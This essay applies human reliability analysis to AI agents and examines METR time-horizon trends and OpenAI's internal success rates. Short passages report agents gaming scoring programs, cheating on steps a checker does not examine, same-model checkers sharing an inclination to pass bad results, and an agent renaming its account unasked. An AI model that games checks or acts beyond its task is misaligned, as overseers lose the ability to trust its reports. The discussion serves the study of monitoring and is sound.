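Choosing a level of dependence takes judgement. Swain and Guttmann say that dependence increases when actions are close together in space or time, when they serve the same function, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. They advise analysts to choose the higher level when in doubt. They usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure that someone is following, but an operator who never starts the procedure omits all of its steps at once.

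They also tell analysts to recheck any extremely low joint probability. Minimum values for such probabilities have since been disputed. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) suggest that the original statement about them may have been a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, although analysts have often read it as an absolute limit.

The five levels have little evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann chose values that seemed to give believable answers, called them interim, and asked others to test them. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unmodified for more than four decades. Yang and Park's first attempt to measure d used student operators on a simplified reactor simulator, because professionals hardly ever made mistakes on it. Their estimates of d for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate depends on one or two people who failed at both actions,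 out of 12 to 16 who attempted them. If nobody had failed at both actions in a pair, its estimate would have been zero. Yang and Park show no such pairs, so their figures may well overstate typical dependence.

In a newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst asks how the first failure changes the situation in which later actions take place, instead of assigning a level of dependence. This suits agents better than a fixed percentage does, because a wrong edit to a file changes what later steps read.

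### Cockpits and control towers

Air traffic control has its own version of these methods, called Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). Like HEART, it starts with error rates for types of controller behaviour and adjusts them for working conditions. Kirwan and Gibson (2007) laid the groundwork for it in *CARA*, and warned that recent accidents had shown the industry could not take its reputation for high reliability for granted. In *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, Gibson and Kirwan tried the method on three real safety cases (documents that argue a system is safe enough to use), including one for a landing guidance system.

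Airlines rely on cross-checking in the cockpit. One pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out deviations, and on many checklists one pilot reads an item aloud and the other confirms it. A checklist is good at preventing omissions if the crew remembers to start it. But the two pilots' errors are far from independent, because the pilots have similar training, read similar instruments and may misunderstand the situation in the same way. Under THERP's guidelines, an analyst could not simply multiply their error rates to get the chance that both err.

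Aviation's best-known reliability figure applies to equipment. Under American and European certification rules for large airliners, a catastrophic system failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, and the result depends on how independent they assume those failures are. Suppose either of two control channels can keep an aircraft safe, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the target. If 1% of failures disable both channels, the rate is about once in ten million hours, 100 times the permitted rate. For this reason, some airliners carry flight-control computers with different hardware and software, so that one design fault is less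 likely to disable them all.

### How accurate are the predictions?

HRA estimates are hard to check because the errors that matter most are rare. In the International HRA Empirical Study, fourteen crews handled steam generator leaks on a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts estimated the crews' chances of failing at particular actions without seeing the results, and the study compared those estimates with what happened. Bell and Williams cite this work as support for HEART, though they are not neutral, since Williams invented the method. They say that validation studies found HEART's estimates broadly in line with known data, and its insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods.

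The analysts often disagreed widely, and their probabilities for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more. In a later US study, more than one team applied the same method to the same scenarios, and their estimates still differed considerably, so differences in method could not have been the only cause of the disagreement.

Fourteen crews are also too few to test a small probability. If none of them fails at an action, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level. Simulator studies of this size can show whether analysts recognise which actions are difficult and why, but they can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

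Swain and Guttmann based many of their human error probabilities on their own judgement. They had most confidence in these numbers for routine work governed by rules, and called applications to unusual situations highly speculative. They thought the probabilities were good enough for comparing one plant layout or procedure with another, and for rough comparisons between plants. For anyone who applies the methods to AI agents, making such comparisons is probably a better aim than predicting an absolute rate of accidents.

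### Copies of one model as checkers

An easy way to check an agent's work is to have another copy of the same model review it. Under THERP's guidelines, this is close to the worst case for dependence, because dependence grows with similarity of training and the two copies have had the same training.

Starting the second copy with an empty context removes only some of the dependence. Swain and Guttmann describe a man checking his own tax return. If he immediately re-adds a column of figures in the same direction, they assume high dependence. If he re-adds it in the opposite direction, they assume low dependence rather than none, because he could still misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits 24 hours and starts again, his arithmetic is essentially independent of the first attempt. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he is likely to interpret it as he did the day before,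 so dependence stays high or complete.

A fresh copy of a model resembles the man after 24 hours. It starts without the earlier working, so random slips should rarely recur, which fits the nearly independent votes in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. But it still tends to interpret problems the same way and has the same gaps in knowledge, which fits the moves in Checkers Jumping that models repeatedly got wrong. A model's d therefore has to be estimated separately for different kinds of error.

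Repeated attempts at the same task give a rough idea of how large d can be. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, with the same 61% chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been 2%. On METR's tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each mixed task, a copy fails half the time overall, but 83% of the time when another copy has failed the same task. That corresponds to a d of about 67%, between THERP's high and complete levels.

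This doesn't measure checking. Reviewing an answer can be easier than producing one, which would lower dependence. But the reviewer also sees the faulty answer and may be drawn towards it, as the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were. A direct test would give a model flawed work from its own copies and from a different model, with errors of similar difficulty, and compare how many errors it missed in each set.

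If the estimate applied to checking, a second copy would add little. The table assumes that an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and that a checker with the same basic error rate reviews each step before the next begins.

| Dependence between agent and checker | Errors that get through | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1% | 69 steps |
| 67% (the GPT-5 estimate) | 0.67% | 103 steps |
| High (50%) | 0.505% | 137 steps |
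| Low (5%) | 0.06% | 1,165 steps |
| Zero | 0.01% | 6,931 steps |

Adding more copies might not help much either, and THERP's simplifications could mislead here. The handbook's model considers only the action immediately before, so under high dependence each further check halves the remaining errors, and ten checks would remove 99.9% of them. But if the 50% figure arises because no copy can detect half the errors, the first check would catch nearly all the detectable ones and the next nine would catch almost no more. The two cases look the same with one checker, so an experimenter would need at least three copies to tell them apart. The second case seems more likely for errors that come from missing knowledge.

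The tax example also suggests two remedies. One is to use a checker that approaches the problem by another route, as a different model might, and as the man does when he adds upwards. The other is to give the checker its own evidence. In the handbook's example, a tax firm that works from a client's figures can correct the arithmetic but cannot notice a believable expense that the client got wrong. A checker that reads only an agent's summary has the same limitation. To catch such errors, it has to run the program or look up the original record.

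### What else carries over to agents

Breaking a run into parts and asking where errors enter works for agents as well as for human operators. Wang and colleagues did this with their 95 failed runs, using the vocabulary of dependable computing instead of an HRA method. They traced 34 failures to the execution of a step, 24 to planning and 13 to task setup. In 37 of the 88 runs where they could compare the two, the fault came before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive, so a checker placed at that step would have run only after the fault had occurred.

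Their study also shows why THERP puts people and equipment in the same tree. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Most of these runs were labeled as the fault of a different agent. An estimate of the model's error rate based on those labels would partly reflect failures in the software around it.

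The published human error rates don't apply to AI agents. HEART's multipliers come from experiments on people, and some cover conditions, such as lost sleep, that don't affect agents. A table of error rates for agents would also go out of date quickly. THERP's numbers have stayed in use for 40 years because people change slowly, whereas a new model can make last year's measurements useless.

Agents are much easier to test than human operators. Swain and Guttmann say the best way to assess dependence is to have people do both tasks many times and calculate the conditional probabilities from the results. They could rarely do this with reactor crews, but anyone with a computing budget can do it with an agent. If an agent makes a certain error 1% of the time, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 such errors, enough to distinguish a checker that misses half of them from one that misses 5%. Testers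 would have to repeat the measurement for every important model and kind of task.

A harder problem is that HRA depends on the analyst knowing the procedure. Operators of nuclear plants mostly follow written steps, so the analyst can draw the tree in advance. An agent usually works out its own steps, and two runs of the same task may have few in common. Even a retry may not repeat the original action. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes its request anew each time, so the second version can differ from the first and get past software that blocks duplicates. THERP has a category, extraneous acts, for actions that nobody asked for, but Swain and Guttmann concede that an analyst will never foresee them all. An analyst would probably not have included a branch for the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner".

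Event trees also don't account for intent, because their probabilities describe people who are trying to do the job and sometimes fail. METR's reviewers sometimes find that an agent has gamed its scoring program, which is not a slip that occurs at a fixed rate. If an agent can tell which steps a checker will examine, it can behave well on those and cheat on the others, so the probability of an error depends on the safeguard meant to catch it. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may share the inclination to let the result pass, which a value of d measured on honest mistakes would not reflect.

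## How fast has the length of completed tasks grown?

METR's series of time horizons is the longest record of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete has grown. It starts with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* puts GPT-2's 50% horizon at two seconds and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, at about 50 minutes. This is a 1,500-fold increase, or one doubling every 6.8 months. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time, 212 days (about seven months), when they fitted a line through all the leading models of those years.

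An exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because the data contain no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

### From seconds to a working week

The seven-month doubling time is an average over years in which the pace changed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Progress in that period was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Greenblatt had thought horizons could jump to eight hours by August 2025, because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning.

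In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged task set that added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised 53. METR used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. These did not include GPT-2 and its immediate successors, so the long-run trend still relies on their old scores, and its doubling time stayed at 196 days. For newer models, the choice of tasks made a clear difference.

| Task suite | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
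|---|---|---|---|
| Original (170 tasks) | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Enlarged (228 tasks) | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original | 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Enlarged | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The enlarged suite lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two estimates of the doubling time since 2023 are compatible, since their 95% intervals overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), but changing the tasks shortened the estimate by a fifth.

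The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after this release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

The suite soon began to run out of hard tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March her forecast already looked much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 could have been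 no better than its predecessor or 12 times better. Cotra also reported that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. With so few tasks left that the best model always failed, the suite could hardly be used to measure how much better the next model was. METR issued its warning about readings above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

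Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months) on the longer tasks in METR's update of 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but do worse on tasks that call for judgment. If a working week means 40 hours, the leading models had reached Cotra's 80th percentile six weeks before the end of the year.

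A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened. The update's interval excludes the old pace of six to seven months. But the update does not show that growth sped up during 2026, because the interval includes both of the enlarged suite's recent estimates, 131 days and 89 days. Newsroom America wrote that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure in 2025 was seven months, and four months was the pace of the most recent models.

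Kinniment and colleagues' naive extrapolation of the trend reaches 200 hours, a little over a month of full-time work, in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings. These would take about five months at the low end of the interval for the doubling time and about eleven at the high end, so the date could fall anywhere from April to November 2027. The 40-hour starting point is also uncertain, and if it is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves another 3.6 months earlier or later.

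### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

An error that shifts all of METR's human times by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the November pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. An error of that size matters when judging whether a model can do a particular two-day job, but much less when forecasting the next few years.

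An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend. METR's human times are least reliable for long tasks, since on the enlarged suite it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler also points to a possible bias that the public data cannot confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, they would have finished sooner than typical professionals, and the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

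Suppose METR's one-minute tasks are timed correctly, its eight-hour tasks would really take a typical professional 16 hours, and the error grows steadily in between. That makes 9.9 doublings between the two kinds of task instead of 8.9, so a doubling time of 131 days should have been 118. If the eight-hour tasks would really take four hours, it should have been 148. These errors could easily explain a disagreement between two estimates of the recent pace, but they would have to be enormous to turn exponential growth into something much slower. They could be larger on the November suite, which extends further into the range of task lengths that METR has to estimate.

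The software METR uses to run its tests also affects the measured time horizons. When METR moved the tests to a new platform, GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, although the model had not changed. Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270, well within the margin of error.

### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so two doublings at different points on the chart can represent different amounts of progress. They do not challenge the exponential growth, and their statistical model does not use release dates. Their method substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference to the horizons of the strongest models.

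Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model from which tasks it solved, without converting the score back into human time. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore reflect a steady rise in general ability, for which "length of task" is a convenient but slightly inaccurate label.

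Other work suggests the label is more accurate. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line relating difficulty for AI to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and the line explained 81% of the variation. But a line can fit well over a range from one second to many hours and still miss a stretch in the middle where difficulty does not rise with human time.

It is also unclear whether tasks much longer than the old ones would follow the same trend, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why they should. If 200-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 40-hour ones, a small improvement will move the horizon from 40 hours to more than 200. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better at the same rate. METR's extrapolation to July 2027 assumes that neither happens.

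Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another, and so cannot measure the speed of progress. This objection only partly applies to human time, because an hour of a professional's work is a real quantity with a price. The chart can show that a model's horizon has doubled in hours. It can't show whether the model's underlying ability has doubled, though forecasts of useful work may not require knowing this.

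### Growth in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other domains, including self-driving and computer use. It used a method that can work from coarser data, and the data for many of the benchmarks it used were less robust than METR's own.

If two fields grow at the same rate, the gap between them can be expressed as a delay. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and operating a computer by sight is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Computer use would therefore be three to four years behind if the doubling time is seven months, or about a year and a half to two years behind if it is 3.6 months. This assumes that the field that is behind grows as fast as the other, which is less certain where developers can't check answers automatically and train on the results.

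METR's method doesn't work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian recall that when METR tried it on questions about videos, the time humans needed barely predicted whether a model would succeed, and METR doubted that a horizon was a sound measure there. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. It got usable horizons but warned that they depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. Growth within one benchmark is therefore easier to trust than a comparison of horizons between two benchmarks.

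### From growth to error rates

Under the pⁿ model, if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the per-step error rate halves at the same rate. The table shows what the constant-hazard version of the model implies.

| Model | 50% horizon | Implied chance of failing in each minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 h | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 0.32% |
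| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | 0.10% |
| Leading models (November 2026) | about 40 h | 0.03% |

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds one. Each added nine cuts the error rate tenfold, which is equivalent to 3.3 halvings. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, agents would have gained a nine roughly every two years, and at the November pace they would gain one every year.

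The error rates in the last column were calculated, not measured. Each is 0.693 divided by the horizon (with a small correction for GPT-4), which assumes a constant hazard, and a different success curve would give different rates from the same horizons. If the curve is a Weibull with a κ of 0.6, the value Ord thought typical, each doubling of the horizon cuts failures on a given short task by about a third instead of a half. Ten doublings then cut failures 64-fold instead of 1,024-fold, and adding a nine of reliability takes 20 months instead of 12 at the November pace. On the Project Euler puzzles, METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay produced similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* concludes that the fitted horizons are summaries and do not measure a mechanism.

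Even if the curve is right, a falling failure rate does not necessarily mean that agents make fewer mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. Any of these improvements could double an agent's time horizon.

- Repair does it if an agent that used to fix half of its errors now fixes three quarters of them.
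- Planning does it if the agent finds a route with half as many steps, since the human task time stays the same.
- Knowledge works by changing which tasks are possible. Suppose the agent in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks learns enough about the hard ones to raise their half-life from 30 minutes to four hours. Its overall horizon then rises from 90 minutes to five and a half hours. On the tasks it was already good at, it is exactly as error-prone as before.

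The distinction matters for predicting reliability on simple work from the trend. Fewer slips would make an agent more reliable on every task, including the ten-minute jobs it already does well, whereas new knowledge might lengthen the horizon fourfold without changing the failure rate on those jobs.

An experimenter could separate these causes by giving successive models the same short steps, with the plan and necessary knowledge supplied and no chance to correct mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. METR's repeated runs also allow a rougher test. If fewer slips were the only change, a model with twice the horizon of its predecessor would succeed on each task at about the square root of the old rate. A 2% success rate would rise to 14%, and a 50% rate would rise to 71%. If a task went from almost never solved to almost always solved within a single doubling, that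 would suggest the older model lacked knowledge or an ability the task required. METR publishes its run data, so anyone could count these jumps, though with six to eight attempts per task, a model with a true success rate of 14% will often have no successes.

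## Do benchmark time horizons carry over to real work?

METR's trend is useful to employers and forecasters mainly as a guide to real work, but it could mislead them in two ways. Agents might be limited to much shorter tasks at work than on the benchmark, or their horizon at work might grow more slowly. As with errors in METR's human times, a fixed gap matters less than a difference in growth rate. If the horizon at work is 16 times shorter but grows at the same rate, it is only four doublings behind the benchmark horizon, or about 14 months at METR's November 2026 pace.

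Kwa and colleagues worked through an example with o1, an OpenAI model that had a 39-minute horizon. If the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, it would reach a month of work in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years, but if each doubling took twice as long, reaching a month would take another 4.8 years.

### Messy tasks in METR's suite

METR uses "messiness" to describe features of real work that clean tests leave out, such as unclear goals, missing context, irreversible actions and slow feedback. In the 2025 paper, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 such features, including limited resources, novel problems and environments that change on their own. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rose at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of levelling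 off.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in the METR paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks. He thinks this should have been the headline result because those tasks most resemble real work. The figure is now out of date, since the newest models in the paper are from early 2025. If the messier tasks also tended to be longer, the figure reflects length as well as messiness.

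The reassuring result about growth is also limited because it comes from comparing two halves of a suite in which programs scored every task and no task involved another agent. The comparison doesn't show whether the result holds when a person has to judge the work or when the job depends on colleagues.

The records of failed runs suggest how messiness causes failures. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function that it could not probe freely, so it had no easy way to check an answer. Agents were also slow to look for information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file documenting a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. Half of the 32 failed o1 runs that the researchers examined ended because the agent gave up early or submitted its work without checking it. Missing feedback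 mostly reduces the share of errors that an agent repairs, which shortens its horizon.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Code can pass every automated test and still be unfit to use. It may be hard to read, break the project's conventions or lack tests of its own. In August 2025 METR compared test results with reviewers' judgments on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but the reviewers found none of it ready to merge as it stood.

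Later agents did better, but a large gap remained. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software problems that accepts a solution if it passes the project's tests. According to *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, project maintainers rejected half of the agents' test-passing code changes because the code was poor or broke conventions.

Rejections on this scale can leave an agent with no horizon at a given success rate, rather than just shortening it by a fixed factor. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. If reviewers reject 20% of its test-passing work, regardless of task length, its 50% horizon falls to 67 minutes. It no longer has an 80% horizon, because it would have to pass the tests every time to get 80% of its work accepted. If reviewers reject half, it has no 50% horizon either.

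That calculation sets a strict standard for agents. Maintainers also reject code written by people, and a contributor normally gets comments and tries again. A rejected change that needs ten minutes of tidying is far more useful than one that needs rewriting, but the calculation counts both as failures.

Reviewing an agent's work takes time too. In a small experiment for the 2025 paper, METR's staff graded agents' solutions to a handful of real problems in their own code, taking an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt. At that rate, if a failed attempt is useless and a maintainer could fix the problem in five minutes, giving it to an agent saves time only if the agent succeeds on more than 70% of attempts. For a 20-minute problem, an 18% success rate is enough. A low success rate on long tasks can be more useful than a higher one on short tasks, provided that reviewing stays quick.

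### Records from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at work its own researchers gave them, where success means finishing without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
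|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Leading models in November had a benchmark horizon of about 40 hours, so on METR's curve they should succeed at far more than half of such tasks. Success rates also varied widely by the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. On the example curve with a slope of 0.6, that gap corresponds to a 16-fold difference in task length. The two figures don't control for length, so the serving jobs may simply have been longer.

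OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not isolate changes in the models. If people give agents only the jobs they expect to go well, the success rate goes up. As agents improve, the same people hand over harder jobs, which hides part of the improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers OpenAI's previous report, says that researchers were assigning longer and more complex tasks. For example, if half of October's two-to-four-hour tasks were of a kind nobody would have delegated in March, and agents completed 20% of those, they must have completed 72% of the rest to reach 46% overall.

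It matters just as much whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the previous report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply a total rate above 70%. METR's agents get no help, so the unaided rate is the right one to compare with the benchmark, but it understates how useful the agents are. In a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them. Even so, OpenAI describes people as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

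The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that the success charts in the previous report also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 30 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents completed 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI revised its method for the November comparison.

### Is the gap really 33-fold?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these records to argue against forecasts based on METR's chart. He also used internal figures that Google published in the model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. He claims that at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing.

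Naam estimates the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, into a METR horizon. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's internal figure with his estimate for the same model. He also estimates that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These larger ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures throughout, the benchmark estimates behind the ratios of 33 and 41 were a little over six hours.

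An 80% horizon of six hours is believable for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. For earlier leading models, the 50% horizon was usually four to ten times the 80% horizon, so this model's 80% horizon should be between four and ten hours. The 26.7-hour estimate is much harder to believe because it is two thirds of the 50% horizon. Even with a constant hazard, which gives the highest 80% horizon of the usual curves, it would be only a third. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably several times too high, but this objection doesn't apply to the ratios of 33 and 41.

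The internal data have a different weakness, because agents succeeded less than half the time in both bands of OpenAI's table. Calculating an 80% horizon from them therefore means extrapolating to much shorter tasks. The next table shows how much that horizon depends on the choice of curve. It represents each band by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| Curve | 50% horizon, October | Growth since March | 80% horizon, October | Growth since March |
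|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.1 h | 1.9-fold | 59 min | 1.9-fold |
| Logistic | 2.2 h | 2.6-fold | 16 min | 1.3-fold |
| Weibull | 2.2 h | 3.8-fold | 10 min | 3.1-fold |

The 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios falls between the logistic and Weibull results. A constant hazard would give a figure five times as long, but it fits the data badly. Under a constant hazard, success would have dropped from 46% to about 21% when task length doubled, but it dropped only to 35%. Naam's figure for OpenAI is therefore a reasonable extrapolation, but using it to decide which ten-minute jobs to delegate would mean relying on a guess about how success varies with task length.

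Naam also answers critics who say that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. This objection is stronger for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. METR had people complete each of its original tasks at least once to confirm it was possible, whereas a researcher at work may ask for something impossible. Impossible requests cap the success rate, as broken tasks do in a benchmark, and if a fifth of all requests are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero. Removing the impossible requests from OpenAI's October figures would raise the logistic estimate from 16 minutes to 44.

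At 50% success, the comparison needs much less extrapolation. A benchmark horizon of about 40 hours is 13 to 18 times the two to three hours in the table. The models may not be equally strong, because METR's figure is for the best ones available, while OpenAI's is for the models its staff were using. Still, a gap this large would be hard to explain by the choice of curve alone.

Much of the gap could come from how the two organisations count human time. METR measures how long a task takes people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave four of METR's real coding problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers, and agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the code, one of its three-hour tasks might take a newcomer 15 hours or more. A ratio near the top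 of the contractors' range could account for the whole gap. But the largest ratios came from five-minute fixes, where newcomers spend most of their time finding their way around the code. On the one 20-minute problem, the ratio was between five and six, and it may be smaller for work that takes days.

### Why compounding predicts a gap

The argument about per-step reliability gives a reason to expect agents to do worse at work, quite apart from how anyone measures it. Real jobs include steps that the benchmark removes, such as finding out what the requester meant, getting access to a system, or noticing that a colleague has changed a file. Each can go wrong, and in the simple model the hazards add up. If the agent's horizon would be H₁ with only the benchmark's risks and H₂ with only the extra ones, its horizon with both is

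1/H = 1/H₁ + 1/H₂

A 40-hour benchmark horizon and a 2.2-hour horizon at work imply that H₂ is about 2.3 hours. Nearly all failures would then come from the extra risks, and doubling the benchmark horizon to 80 hours would lengthen the horizon at work by only 3%. Improving the skills the benchmark tests is much like improving the 99 good steps in the earlier example but not the bad one.

Real work adds some requirements that apply once per task, however long the task is. Suppose an agent with a 40-hour benchmark horizon and a slope of 0.6 must also understand the request, find the right files, get the necessary access, fit in with other people's work and satisfy a reviewer. If it manages each of these 90% of the time, independently, it manages all five 59% of the time. Its 50% horizon drops from 40 hours to 5.5, and it has no 80% horizon because its success rate can't exceed 59%. This is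 one way the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons can be much wider at 80% success than at 50%.

Raising the five success rates from 90% to 95% would lengthen the 50% horizon from 5.5 hours to 20 without changing the benchmark result. Progress on real work can therefore be faster than progress on the benchmark if developers work on these requirements, and much slower if they don't.

### Does the growth rate carry over?

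In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At those success rates, the length of task they could do more than doubled in seven months, whatever the shape of the curve relating success to task length. At METR's pace, it would have nearly quadrupled. Estimates based on OpenAI's data put growth in the 50% horizon between 1.9-fold and 3.8-fold, which is compatible with growth at METR's rate or at about half of it.

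They are harder to reconcile with the idea that agents improved only at the clean part of the work. If H₂ had stayed at 2.3 hours while the benchmark horizon grew fourfold to 40 hours, the horizon at work would have grown by about 16%. Agents probably got better at handling mess as well, unless OpenAI's staff had started to choose easier tasks. The previous report suggests they were choosing harder ones.

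Naam reaches a gloomier conclusion because he looks at 80% success, and finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. He may be right, but growth at 80% is the least certain estimate from these records. A logistic curve fitted to the same four success rates gives a doubling time of about 19 months, while a Weibull curve gives about four months. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing success rates for tasks of a few minutes, where agents succeed about 80% of the time.

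Witkin gives a different reason to expect slower growth. He suspects that people with the right expertise would finish METR's long tasks much faster but the shortest ones only slightly faster, which would make the true doubling time longer. The contractors' results are weak evidence against this, though four problems are too few to settle the question. Contractors took 69 to 93 minutes on problems that took maintainers 5 minutes, and 113 minutes where maintainers took 20, so the maintainers' times were proportionally further apart.

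There is hardly any growth rate to compare for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America describes two tests of such work in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on the first test, where METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer models' rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful.

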